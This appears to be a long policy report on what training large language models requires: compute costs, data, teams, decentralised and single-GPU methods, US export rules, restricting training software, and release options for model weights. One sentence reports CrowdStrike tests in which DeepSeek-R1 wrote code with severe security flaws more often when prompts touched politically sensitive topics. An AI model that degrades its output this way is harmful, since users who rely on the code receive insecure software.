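Training Apertus took about six times as much computation as training Olmo 3, but Apertus did worse when Ai2 tested both models before post-training. Olmo 3 32B averaged 61.9 in mathematics to Apertus 70B's 39.7, and 39.7 in programming to Apertus's 23.3. The gap was smaller on multiple-choice science questions, at 74.5 to 70.0. The comparison favours Olmo because Ai2, Olmo's developer, chose the tests and most of them are in English. Apertus's Swiss team used about 40 per cent of its data for other languages and left out websites that had opted out of AI training. Even so, gaps this large suggest that data and training recipe can outweigh a sixfold difference in computation.

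After post-training, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B performed close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo scored 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9 on a 2025 mathematics competition, and 86.4 to Qwen's 88.8 on a broad knowledge test. A non-profit can therefore match a good open-weight model of moderate size, though not the best models of late 2026.

### Processors, and the cost of DeepSeek-V3

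Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 32B at $2.75 million, including time lost to crashes, based on using 1,024 H100s for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. At the measured speed of 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, the main pretraining stage would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took about 977,000, a quarter more.

The main run of Apertus 70B used about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at the same price. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the GPU-hour figure is an underestimate because it leaves out failures and slow early stretches. They think repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

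The best-known figure for training cost is DeepSeek's. Its December 2024 report on V3 gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs that NVIDIA made for China. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training on longer passages took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

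That is the cost of repeating the final run if everything is already known and nothing goes wrong. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of preparing the text. Post-training looks especially cheap because some of the examples came from R1, another DeepSeek model, whose training is not included in the total.

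Experiments can use more computing than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the final training of released models used less than half of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

The price of $2 an hour also holds only if a team can rent thousands of connected GPUs for exactly as long as it needs them. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) notes that a fully equipped server can cost more than $510,000. At that price, a 256-server cluster the size of DeepSeek's would cost over $130 million. The BLOOM and Apertus teams avoided this expense by using public supercomputers.

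### Data and the recipe

General text is now the easiest of these inputs to get. Besides Ai2's 9 trillion tokens, a team can download several large collections from NVIDIA and Hugging Face. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Lambert recalled that for a long time only two or three public datasets had been serious candidates for pretraining. He also pointed out that companies that publish such data take on legal risk, which helps explain why so few do.

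Specialised data is harder to find and can make a large difference. NVIDIA trained a partly finished Nemotron 3 Nano on another 100 billion tokens that included new legal datasets, and its average on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7. For Ultra's post-training, NVIDIA paid data companies to write research problems that take 50 to 100 web searches to solve, then used MiniMax and GLM models to produce worked solutions. It generated other training examples with DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models, most of them open-weight. A team that follows this recipe starting from random weights therefore still depends on other developers' models.

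A good recipe takes many experiments to develop. Bryan Catanzaro, an NVIDIA vice president, told Lambert that the company runs expensive tests to find the best data mixtures and settings, and that others are welcome to use the results. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives an example of what such work can save. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, developed a mixture-of-experts recipe that was in theory 6.7 times as fast as its earlier dense one, and in practice 3.6 times as fast on the project's TPUs.

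### People who have done it before

More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron. Ettinger and colleagues list 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. The core team for Apertus had 17 people, and dozens of others helped. These groups also developed data, tests and new methods, so their size is an upper bound on the number of people one training run needs.

Much of the team's work went into problems that a framework does not solve. On the Swiss machine, mismatched versions of two networking libraries slowed communication, a fault in the GPU driver made performance unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed servers. Slow file storage delayed the GPUs' work until engineers moved the data to faster drives. The team also had to turn off a Megatron option they suspected of producing false readings late in the run.

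NVIDIA had trouble training Ultra even though it wrote the framework. After about 8 trillion tokens, the model's error began to rise. Engineers traced this to adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, a change they had made to save time, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. At about 16 trillion tokens the error rose again, and they never found out why. They returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion, immediately began reducing the size of the weight updates, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. A less experienced team might have kept searching for the cause while the GPUs sat idle.

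A small group can now attempt a run of this kind if someone else supplies the processors. Marin had ten full-time staff when it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, in August 2026. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The Chinese news article *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the run uses 11 GB200 systems with 792 GPUs in total and needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

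The team wrote its own expert parallelism because it found no mature version for JAX on GPUs. It also trained four smaller models first, for about 1 per cent of the cost of the main run. These trials showed unusually large gradients, which could have ruined the full model, so the team changed the training method. Hall described the first weeks as almost boringly smooth. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

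### The same work with the weights

Teams that start from published weights need far fewer resources. The Singapore project SEA-LION adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for this, including further pretraining on 200 billion tokens. That is about 1 per cent of the 7 million GPU-hours Meta used to train the original.

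Nemotron 3 Super took even less training to adapt. NVIDIA had pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version for Welsh and British users, trained on a mixture of about 712 million tokens, roughly one for every 35,000 in NVIDIA's pretraining. The mixture includes Welsh legislation, debates from the Welsh parliament, and some of NVIDIA's published chat data. Without the weights, NVIDIA's code would have been of little use for this project.

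A team that has a model's weights still has to pay to run it. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent of 1,411 developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty with open models, making these the most commonly named problem.

### Whether the compute barrier is falling

The GPU time needed to reach a given level of quality has fallen quickly. BLOOM took 1.1 million GPU-hours and Olmo 3 32B took 1.4 million, but Olmo is far more capable because of faster GPUs and a better training recipe. Public machines can also handle larger jobs. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European computers.

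The amount of computation needed to match the best models has risen over the same period. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 75 times as many as Apertus. Some researchers are trying to train models without a large cluster, either by linking distant machines or by using a single GPU.

### Training over the internet

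With ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a 72-billion-parameter model would have to exchange at least 144 GB after every step, which is impractical over an internet connection. In decentralised training, each participant instead trains a separate copy for many steps. The participants then exchange only the overall change in their weights, average the changes and continue from the same new model.

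The American start-up Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in October 2024. The company trained it on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100 GPUs in 14 places, all run by participants it had approved. The GPUs trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, the largest of its kind at publication in March 2026. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants worked for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then needed only 70 seconds for the exchange.

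The main reason was compression. The software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. This is a reduction by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB for the whole model. Each participant saves what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so little is lost in the long run.

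Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain. A program checked for useless or malicious contributions by measuring whether a participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helped detect people who copied someone else's work. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of about 17 per round.

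The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It scored 67.1 to Llama 2's 65.6 on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3 on a test of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so the method itself seems to do little harm to quality.

Scale is a bigger problem. Each participant held a full copy of the model, so each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which are among the most expensive on the market. The published batch sizes and round times suggest that training took about 80 days. DeepSeek-V3 needed about seven times as many operations, so the same participants would have taken about a year and a half to train it.

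*Agora* (2026) tries to lower the hardware requirement by splitting the model into pipeline stages, so that a contributor can hold just one. Its public run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026, using about a fifteenth of the computation of Covenant-72B. The organisers ran the first and last stages entirely on their own machines and kept four of their machines in each of the other stages, so the run did not depend on volunteers alone.

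Much of AI policy assumes that governments can control the most advanced models by watching large clusters. When INTELLECT-1 began, Clark argued in *Import AI 387* that its success would undermine this assumption, because groups could instead pool older chips in many places. Less than two years later, Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. That was still only a fourteenth as much as Apertus, a publicly funded model from the year before, so the assumption holds for now.

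### Training on a single GPU

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 GPU. The GPU's 141 GB of memory is far too little for such a model, so MegaTrain keeps the weights, gradients and optimizer state in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. It needs 12 bytes per parameter instead of the usual 16 because it doesn't keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. A model with 120 billion parameters therefore needs 1.44 TB, just within the machine's 1.5 TB.

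Each training step works as follows:

1. The server sends the first layer's weights to the GPU, which processes the batch with them.
2. While the GPU computes, the next layer's weights are already on their way. The GPU then discards the first layer and continues with the second.
3. In the backward pass, the layers return in reverse order. The GPU recomputes the activations it needs and sends each layer's gradients back to the server.
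4. The server's ordinary processor runs the optimizer and corrects the weights.

Training is much faster when the transfers overlap with the computation. When Yuan and colleagues turned the overlap off for a 14-billion-parameter model, the speed fell from 266 to 183 teraFLOPS. With the overlap on, MegaTrain was 1.84 times as fast as DeepSpeed's version of the same idea. Models fine-tuned with MegaTrain were as accurate as those fine-tuned with other methods.

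A model that fits in memory may still take far too long to train. MegaTrain processed about 6,000 tokens a second when training a 7-billion-parameter model on one GH200. The training times below for a dense 70-billion-parameter model assume 250 teraFLOPS, close to what MegaTrain reached with a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Job on one GPU | Server memory needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 84 GB | 4.6 hours |
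| Fine-tune 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 840 GB | 2 days |
| Pretrain 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 84 GB | 79 years |
| Pretrain 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 840 GB | 800 years |

Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain for post-training and do not suggest using it to pretrain large models. It should be most useful at universities, where high-end GPUs are scarce. They cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two averaged more than one H100 per student. But fine-tuning a large model requires its weights, so MegaTrain makes published weights more valuable and does little for a team that has only code.

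### The US rule on remote use of chips

The United States has aimed its main controls at hardware. Its earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

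The rule is good evidence of what American officials consider scarce, but weaker evidence of how much it will slow anyone down. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that NVIDIA had already weakened to comply with export limits. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article from November 2026, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. Moonshot already has the software, data, recipes and experienced staff, so the delay would come from the shortage of chips alone.

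## Deciding whether to publish or restrict training software

US export controls limit who can buy or rent advanced chips, but anyone can download software for training models on them. The developers of that software could restrict it too, without keeping all of it secret. They can publish some parts and withhold others, such as the kernels, which are small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. They can also choose when to publish, who gets access and how much help to give.

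| Choice | What outsiders get | How a restricted developer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The current code and tested settings | No need to |
| Publish the library but keep the best kernels and recipes | A working framework that is slower or needs more tuning | Write its own kernels and repeat the tuning |
| Delay | Code that is some months old | Use the old version in the meantime |
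| License selectively | Nothing, unless the owner approves them | Use an earlier public copy, another framework or a leaked one |
| Withhold engineering help | The code, but no help from the people who wrote it | Hire engineers with experience |

NVIDIA combines several of these approaches. It develops Megatron Core in public, but Megatron Core relies on cuBLAS, a matrix-multiplication library that NVIDIA gives away without its source code. In 2021, customers had to apply for early access to NeMo. NVIDIA also has teams of engineers who help customers with their projects.

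### Why NVIDIA publishes its training code

Bryan Catanzaro, the NVIDIA vice president who gave Megatron its name, explained the company's reasons in his January 2026 interview with Interconnects. NVIDIA sells computer systems, so it has a chance to sell more whenever AI grows, no matter who builds the models. He compared AI with the internet, whose open technology let retailers and hospitals find their own uses.

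Catanzaro called NVIDIA's investment in its open Nemotron models "actually a business decision", not charity, because the company has to understand AI in depth to design its next chips, including how few bits a model can use for each number and whether developers will favour mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA can't learn all of this from its customers, who keep such results secret because they are expensive to obtain. He was talking about Nemotron and openly developed AI, but the same motive fits the training code, which NVIDIA uses to build Nemotron.

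NVIDIA also wants to reach researchers early. In 2006 its chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote CUDA, then a new system for programming GPUs. Catanzaro, a graduate student at Berkeley, moved part of his machine-learning work to CUDA in about 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times as fast as his CPU code. Other academics later used NVIDIA GPUs to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom. Lambert, the interviewer, suggested that NVIDIA has a great advantage over AMD if most research happens on NVIDIA GPUs. Catanzaro replied that NVIDIA welcomes competition but has a selfish interest in staying close to the research community.

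Catanzaro recalled that when the transformer appeared in 2017, some companies claimed nobody could build such models with NVIDIA hardware. His team built Megatron to prove them wrong and gave little thought to whether others could use the code. NVIDIA received many complaints that it was hard to use. Some employees wanted to split off their own versions, and at times NVIDIA had to bring the code back together. About four teams now share the work and give special attention to Megatron Core. Lambert said founders of new AI companies now tell him to "just use Megatron".

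Catanzaro still thinks much of NVIDIA's software is so hard to use that people give up before they get the full speed of their hardware. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to make the code easier to use as well as to publish it. These motives suggest that NVIDIA will keep the code open, but they aren't evidence that openness is safe, since NVIDIA would have the same motives even if openness were unsafe.

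### The case for restriction

A framework speeds up every developer who uses it. NVIDIA can't publish code that works for a university but not for a company that skips safety tests or a government that builds surveillance tools. The owner of a hosted service can cut off a user who turns out to be hostile, but NVIDIA can't do this once it has published the code.

Another argument is that efficient software weakens chip controls. The controls are based on a chip's peak speed, but the training framework determines how much of that speed a developer can use. For example, the US rule of November 2026 on remote access requires a licence starting at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of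 bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The same threshold applies whatever the MFU, but a company renting just under that number of chips could repeat the pretraining arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3 in about 127 days at 40 per cent MFU, or 169 days at 30 per cent.

Software can make a bigger difference for mixture-of-experts models. Based on the savings Yan and colleagues measured on exchanges between GPUs, a developer without the better software would need about 1.6 to 2.4 times as long. Such software is especially valuable on chips with slow links, like the H800.

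By publishing its training code, NVIDIA also helps Huawei, a Chinese competitor that built MindSpeed on that code. Chinese developers who can't get NVIDIA's chips can therefore still benefit from its code.

### The House letter on NVIDIA and DeepSeek

The US House Select Committee on China (2026) released a letter, dated 28 January 2026, in which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that NVIDIA had undermined chip controls. Moolenaar drew on records the committee had obtained from NVIDIA, and his concern was engineering help, not published code.

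According to Moolenaar, the records show that NVIDIA staff helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". NVIDIA reported internally that DeepSeek-V3 had needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which Moolenaar said was less than American developers typically need for leading models. He argued that NVIDIA had undermined the export controls by enabling DeepSeek to get close to the best performance from weaker chips. He also objected that NVIDIA had proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its own business customers.

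The records cover NVIDIA's activities in 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Moolenaar acknowledged that nothing public at the time linked DeepSeek to the Chinese military, and that NVIDIA had treated it as an ordinary customer. He cited later reports that the military was using DeepSeek's models, including in hospitals and mobilisation planning.

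He made two recommendations:

- The Commerce Department should clarify its rule on the H200, a more powerful chip that the US had just allowed NVIDIA to sell to China, so that military users cannot gain access to it.
- The department should propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. Moolenaar cited tests by the security firm CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive.

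He did not ask for limits on Megatron or other published code, or for a new rule on engineering help.

NVIDIA replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that the administration's critics were unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors. NVIDIA did not address what its engineers did for DeepSeek in either statement. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

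Moolenaar's letter is weak evidence of how much NVIDIA's help achieved. He quoted only short fragments of the records, and DeepSeek had used almost the same words about co-design and GPU-hours in its public report on V3 in December 2024. NVIDIA's staff may just have been repeating DeepSeek's account of its work.

Most of V3's low cost also seems to come from the model's design rather than from unusually fast training. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 343 teraFLOPS per GPU, which is 35 per cent of an H800's 16-bit peak. That speed is ordinary, but hard to reach with a mixture-of-experts model on slow links. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 2.4 times as many GPU-hours to pretrain, mainly because it needed 1.9 times as many operations. V3 needed fewer because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Per GPU, V3's training was only about 1.25 times as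 fast as Llama's, and some of that gain came from doing much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

### Restriction as a tax on computing power

The effect of withholding software is easy to estimate, because the GPU time a job needs is inversely proportional to MFU. If losing access to a framework cuts a developer's MFU from 40 to 30 per cent, the same job needs a third more GPU time. The table shows the effect on a job the size of DeepSeek-V3, assuming that it takes 2.788 million GPU-hours at 40 per cent MFU.

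| MFU | GPU time needed | Days on 2,048 GPUs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 × | 57 | $5.6 million |
| 35% | 1.14 × | 65 | $6.4 million |
| 30% | 1.33 × | 76 | $7.4 million |
| 20% | 2 × | 113 | $11.2 million |
| 10% | 4 × | 227 | $22.3 million |

Withholding software therefore makes training less efficient but doesn't prevent it. A developer without the software can use more chips, train for longer or settle for a smaller model. With the same chips and deadline, using 30 rather than 40 per cent of the chips' capacity means 25 per cent less computation. If the developer keeps the same ratio of text to parameters, the model and the text each shrink by about 13 per cent. A developer whose computing power grows fourfold a year would make up the loss in two and a half months.

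If NVIDIA delayed its releases, outside users could plausibly need up to a third more computing time to train a model, since NVIDIA's reported speed for training DeepSeek-V3 rose by about a third between version 0.16 of its software and June 2026.

A restriction would have to deprive developers of the methods as well as the code to slow them much more. On 1,536 GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues' combination of methods was more than three times as fast as full sharding alone. But they published it in 2021, and a competent team could write its own version from the paper.

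The strongest argument for restricting training software is that it would compound the effect of chip controls. If controls halve a developer's supply of chips and its MFU also falls from 40 to 30 per cent, it has three-eighths of its former computing power. But the delay that Moonshot reportedly expects suggests that chips matter more.

### Ways to avoid the tax

The most capable developers can write their own training software. DeepSeek trained V3 with its own framework, HAI-LLM, so restricting Megatron would not have prevented that training.

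If NVIDIA closed future versions of Megatron Core, developers could also get around the restriction by using the versions already published, which the BSD licence lets anyone keep and share. These would slowly become less useful as new chips and model designs appeared, so a restriction might matter more after a few years than at first. However, AMD, Huawei and many AI companies would have good reason to keep a public version up to date.

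AI agents can also write much of the software. ForgeTrain, the system by He and colleagues, needs a working framework to copy from, but an old public one is enough. In its first nine optimisation steps on MiniCPM4 0.5B, the agent reproduced Megatron's standard techniques, including ZeRO's sharded optimiser and overlapped communication.

Cutting off access to American AI models would not rule out using AI to write training software. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the training engines in the study, but GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote the one for a 130-million-parameter model on Huawei processors. The 130-million-parameter model was the smallest in the study, so this result is only weak evidence about large training jobs.

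Publishing the library but withholding the best kernels would probably delay others only briefly. The agent wrote its own kernels for MiniCPM4 0.5B, and those for matrix multiplication were about as fast as cuBLAS. Its attention kernel reached 45.7 per cent of the GPU's peak in the backward pass, compared with 43.4 for the widely used FlashAttention-3, but was slightly slower in the forward pass. The new kernels raised the whole engine's MFU from 41.66 to 44.13 per cent, so a developer without them would need only about 6 per cent more GPU time.

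### Who would pay

Large companies could avoid slower training most easily because the cost of a private framework hardly depends on how much they use it. Suppose the framework takes 20 engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, or $6 million in total. Raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 30 to 40 per cent cuts the computing bill by a quarter, so the savings exceed the cost of the framework once a developer spends more than $24 million a year on computing. A company that spends $1 billion would save $250 million, but a university that spends $1 million would save only $250,000, less than the cost of one engineer, so it would have to accept the slower training.

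Restricting training software would make public projects harder as well as slower. The Swiss team built Apertus by modifying Megatron-LM, and without it would have needed another framework or far more engineers. Safety researchers sometimes have to train models themselves, for example to test whether removing dangerous material from the training text keeps a model from learning it. Without a shared framework, such experiments would be harder to run and repeat. Outside security researchers would also find it harder to look for flaws in the software.

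NVIDIA could reduce the loss by licensing the code to approved universities. It would then have to vet thousands of groups, and a single leak could make the code public again.

A general ban on publishing frameworks would mostly burden small groups, while the developers that worry governments most could largely avoid it. The case is stronger for delaying publication of a specific new technique that greatly speeds up training on restricted chips. The delay would help only until other developers worked out the technique or published something similar, as DeepSeek did with its tools for exchanging data between GPUs.

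### How US export law treats code and engineering help

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American technology with both civilian and military uses. Published software is largely exempt. The official text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats software as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that this is why the regulations don't apply to most open-source projects.

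If NVIDIA closed its code or licensed it only to chosen customers, new versions would no longer count as published and would come under export regulations. The government would then have powers over them that it lacks over public code. Whether NVIDIA needed a licence to export them would depend on the software, the destination and the user.

The government could also write an exception for training frameworks, as it already has for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Such a rule might face a challenge in court, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the US Constitution protects source code as speech.

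Engineering help differs from publishing code because it goes to a known recipient. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to support AI model training for companies based in China if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Deliberately ignoring warning signs does not exempt them.

NVIDIA's help for DeepSeek would probably not have met that test, and Moolenaar did not accuse the company of breaking export law. The test also covers only some military uses, so knowing that a military hospital would use a model might not meet it.

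### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some models' weights as well as chips. BIS limited the control on weights to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, about 15 times as many as Apertus 70B used.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still have exported controlled weights to most places without a licence. The rule would also have set security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad, but it did not cover training frameworks.

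The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, as Congress's audit office, the GAO, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department removed most of it, including the control on weights, in the November 2026 rule that also restricted remote access to chips.

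### Proposals to control training software

No American proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to have singled out training frameworks. The closest was probably Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill to ban exports of AI technology to China, which was worded broadly enough that it might have covered training software.

The November 2026 rule applies to software associated with the chips it controls, but published frameworks remain outside the regulations. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a loophole in access to chips and servers. Chips were still the main concern at the end of November, when PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported on a debate over whether the US does enough to keep advanced chips from China.

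A framework's owner can target a particular developer most easily by withholding engineering help. The owner knows who is asking for help and can stop providing it at any time, while universities keep access to the code. Before sending engineers, a company can check who owns the customer, who will use the model and whether any military body is involved. Such checks can still miss a great deal. By Moolenaar's own account, a company checking DeepSeek in 2024 would have concluded that it was an ordinary commercial laboratory.

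## Deciding how much of a model to release

A developer with a finished model has several options between keeping it secret and publishing everything. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face ranked them by openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, based on models announced between 2018 and 2022. A more open release lets outsiders study the model more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over its use.

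Solaiman counted staged release as one of her six levels, but it is really a way of moving along the scale over time. Leaving it out, and separating vetted from public access to weights, gives these steps:

| Step | What outsiders can study or change | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing beyond the papers and examples it publishes | Everything | Yes |
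| Hosted service | The model's answers to their prompts | Accounts, prompts and answers | Yes, by closing accounts or the service |
| Service with fine-tuning | Also the behaviour of a custom copy on the developer's machines | Also the customers' training examples | Yes, including the custom copies |
| Vetted access to weights | The model's insides and all of its behaviour | Who received the files, but not what they do with them | Only if every recipient deletes them and nobody has leaked them |
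| Public weights | The same, for anyone with the hardware | Download counts at most | No |
| Fully open | Also the training data, code and recipe | Download counts at most | No |

With a hosted service, the developer can filter requests, limit how much each user generates and withdraw the model. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days of launching it, after users warned of disinformation and other risks. People could still download the weights, which Meta had published separately.

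Outsiders can still learn some details of a hosted model by querying it. EleutherAI, an open research group, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running tests through OpenAI's service. Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model gives them more freedom, but the developer can still check their training examples and delete an altered copy.

Developers can give weights only to vetted researchers, as OpenAI did with four research institutions for GPT-2. This lets the researchers look inside a model and test what happens when they remove its safeguards. Solaiman considers vetting unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share files within their circles, although it is still a barrier. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy online about a week later. The risk of a leak grows with the number of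 recipients. If each of 50 teams has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent.

Anyone can download public weights, but hardware still limits who can use a large model. The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta does not see the prompts people type into their own copies. People can also retrain the model, and PyTorch announced TorchTitan support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day of the release (*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

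### Why publication is permanent

Copies of a published model spread within days. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model, on 25 August 2026. By 2 September people had downloaded them 94,403 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Others had already made compressed versions that need less memory, and one set had 74,544 downloads. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

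These counts overstate the number of users, since one team may download the same files many times. But a recall would have to reach almost every copy. If 99.9 per cent of the first 94,403 disappeared, 94 would remain, and any one would be enough to put the model back online.

The developer also can't repair copies that other people hold. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

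Some developers therefore offer a model as a service before they publish the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them after 11 days. Kimi K3 was also available only as a hosted model for about 11 days, from 16 to 27 July.

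Meta took longer to release its weights. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model in early August and committed five days later to publishing the weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). It released them on 15 October, about ten weeks after the launch. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which may explain part of the wait. It has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

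### Competing definitions of "open"

People usually call a model open if they can download its weights. Its licence may still restrict commercial use (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data, because some of it is private or can't legally be shared. Critics object that nobody can repeat or fully audit a training run without the data.

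Few leading models meet even this standard. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that OSI asks for. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 do exist, so the finding doesn't hold for every model called open.

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two questions that the word "open" often mixes up. Completeness is how many parts of the project the developer has released, and openness is whether their licences let people use them freely. The framework lists 17 parts, three of them optional or recommended extras in at least some releases, and sorts models into three classes:

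- **Class III, Open Model**, requires the model's design, final weights, evaluation results, a technical report, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data.
- **Class I, Open Science**, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a detailed research paper.

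White and colleagues give a model no openness class if any required part has a restrictive licence, however much its developer has released. They call BLOOM only "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses, while Solaiman put it at the fully open end of her scale because BigScience had released all its components.

| Model | Open in everyday use | Model Openness Framework | OSI definition |
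|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Probably Class I | Probably yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Class III at most | No, too little about the data |
| BLOOM | Yes | None, because of the licence | No, because of the licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Yes | None, because of the licence | No, because of the licence and data |

The two formal definitions are useful for researchers who want to repeat a model's training. They are less useful to businesses, because a licence that restricts only a handful of giant companies fails to meet them, just as one that bans all commercial use does. Listing what a developer has released and on what terms is clearer.

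### Licences in 2026

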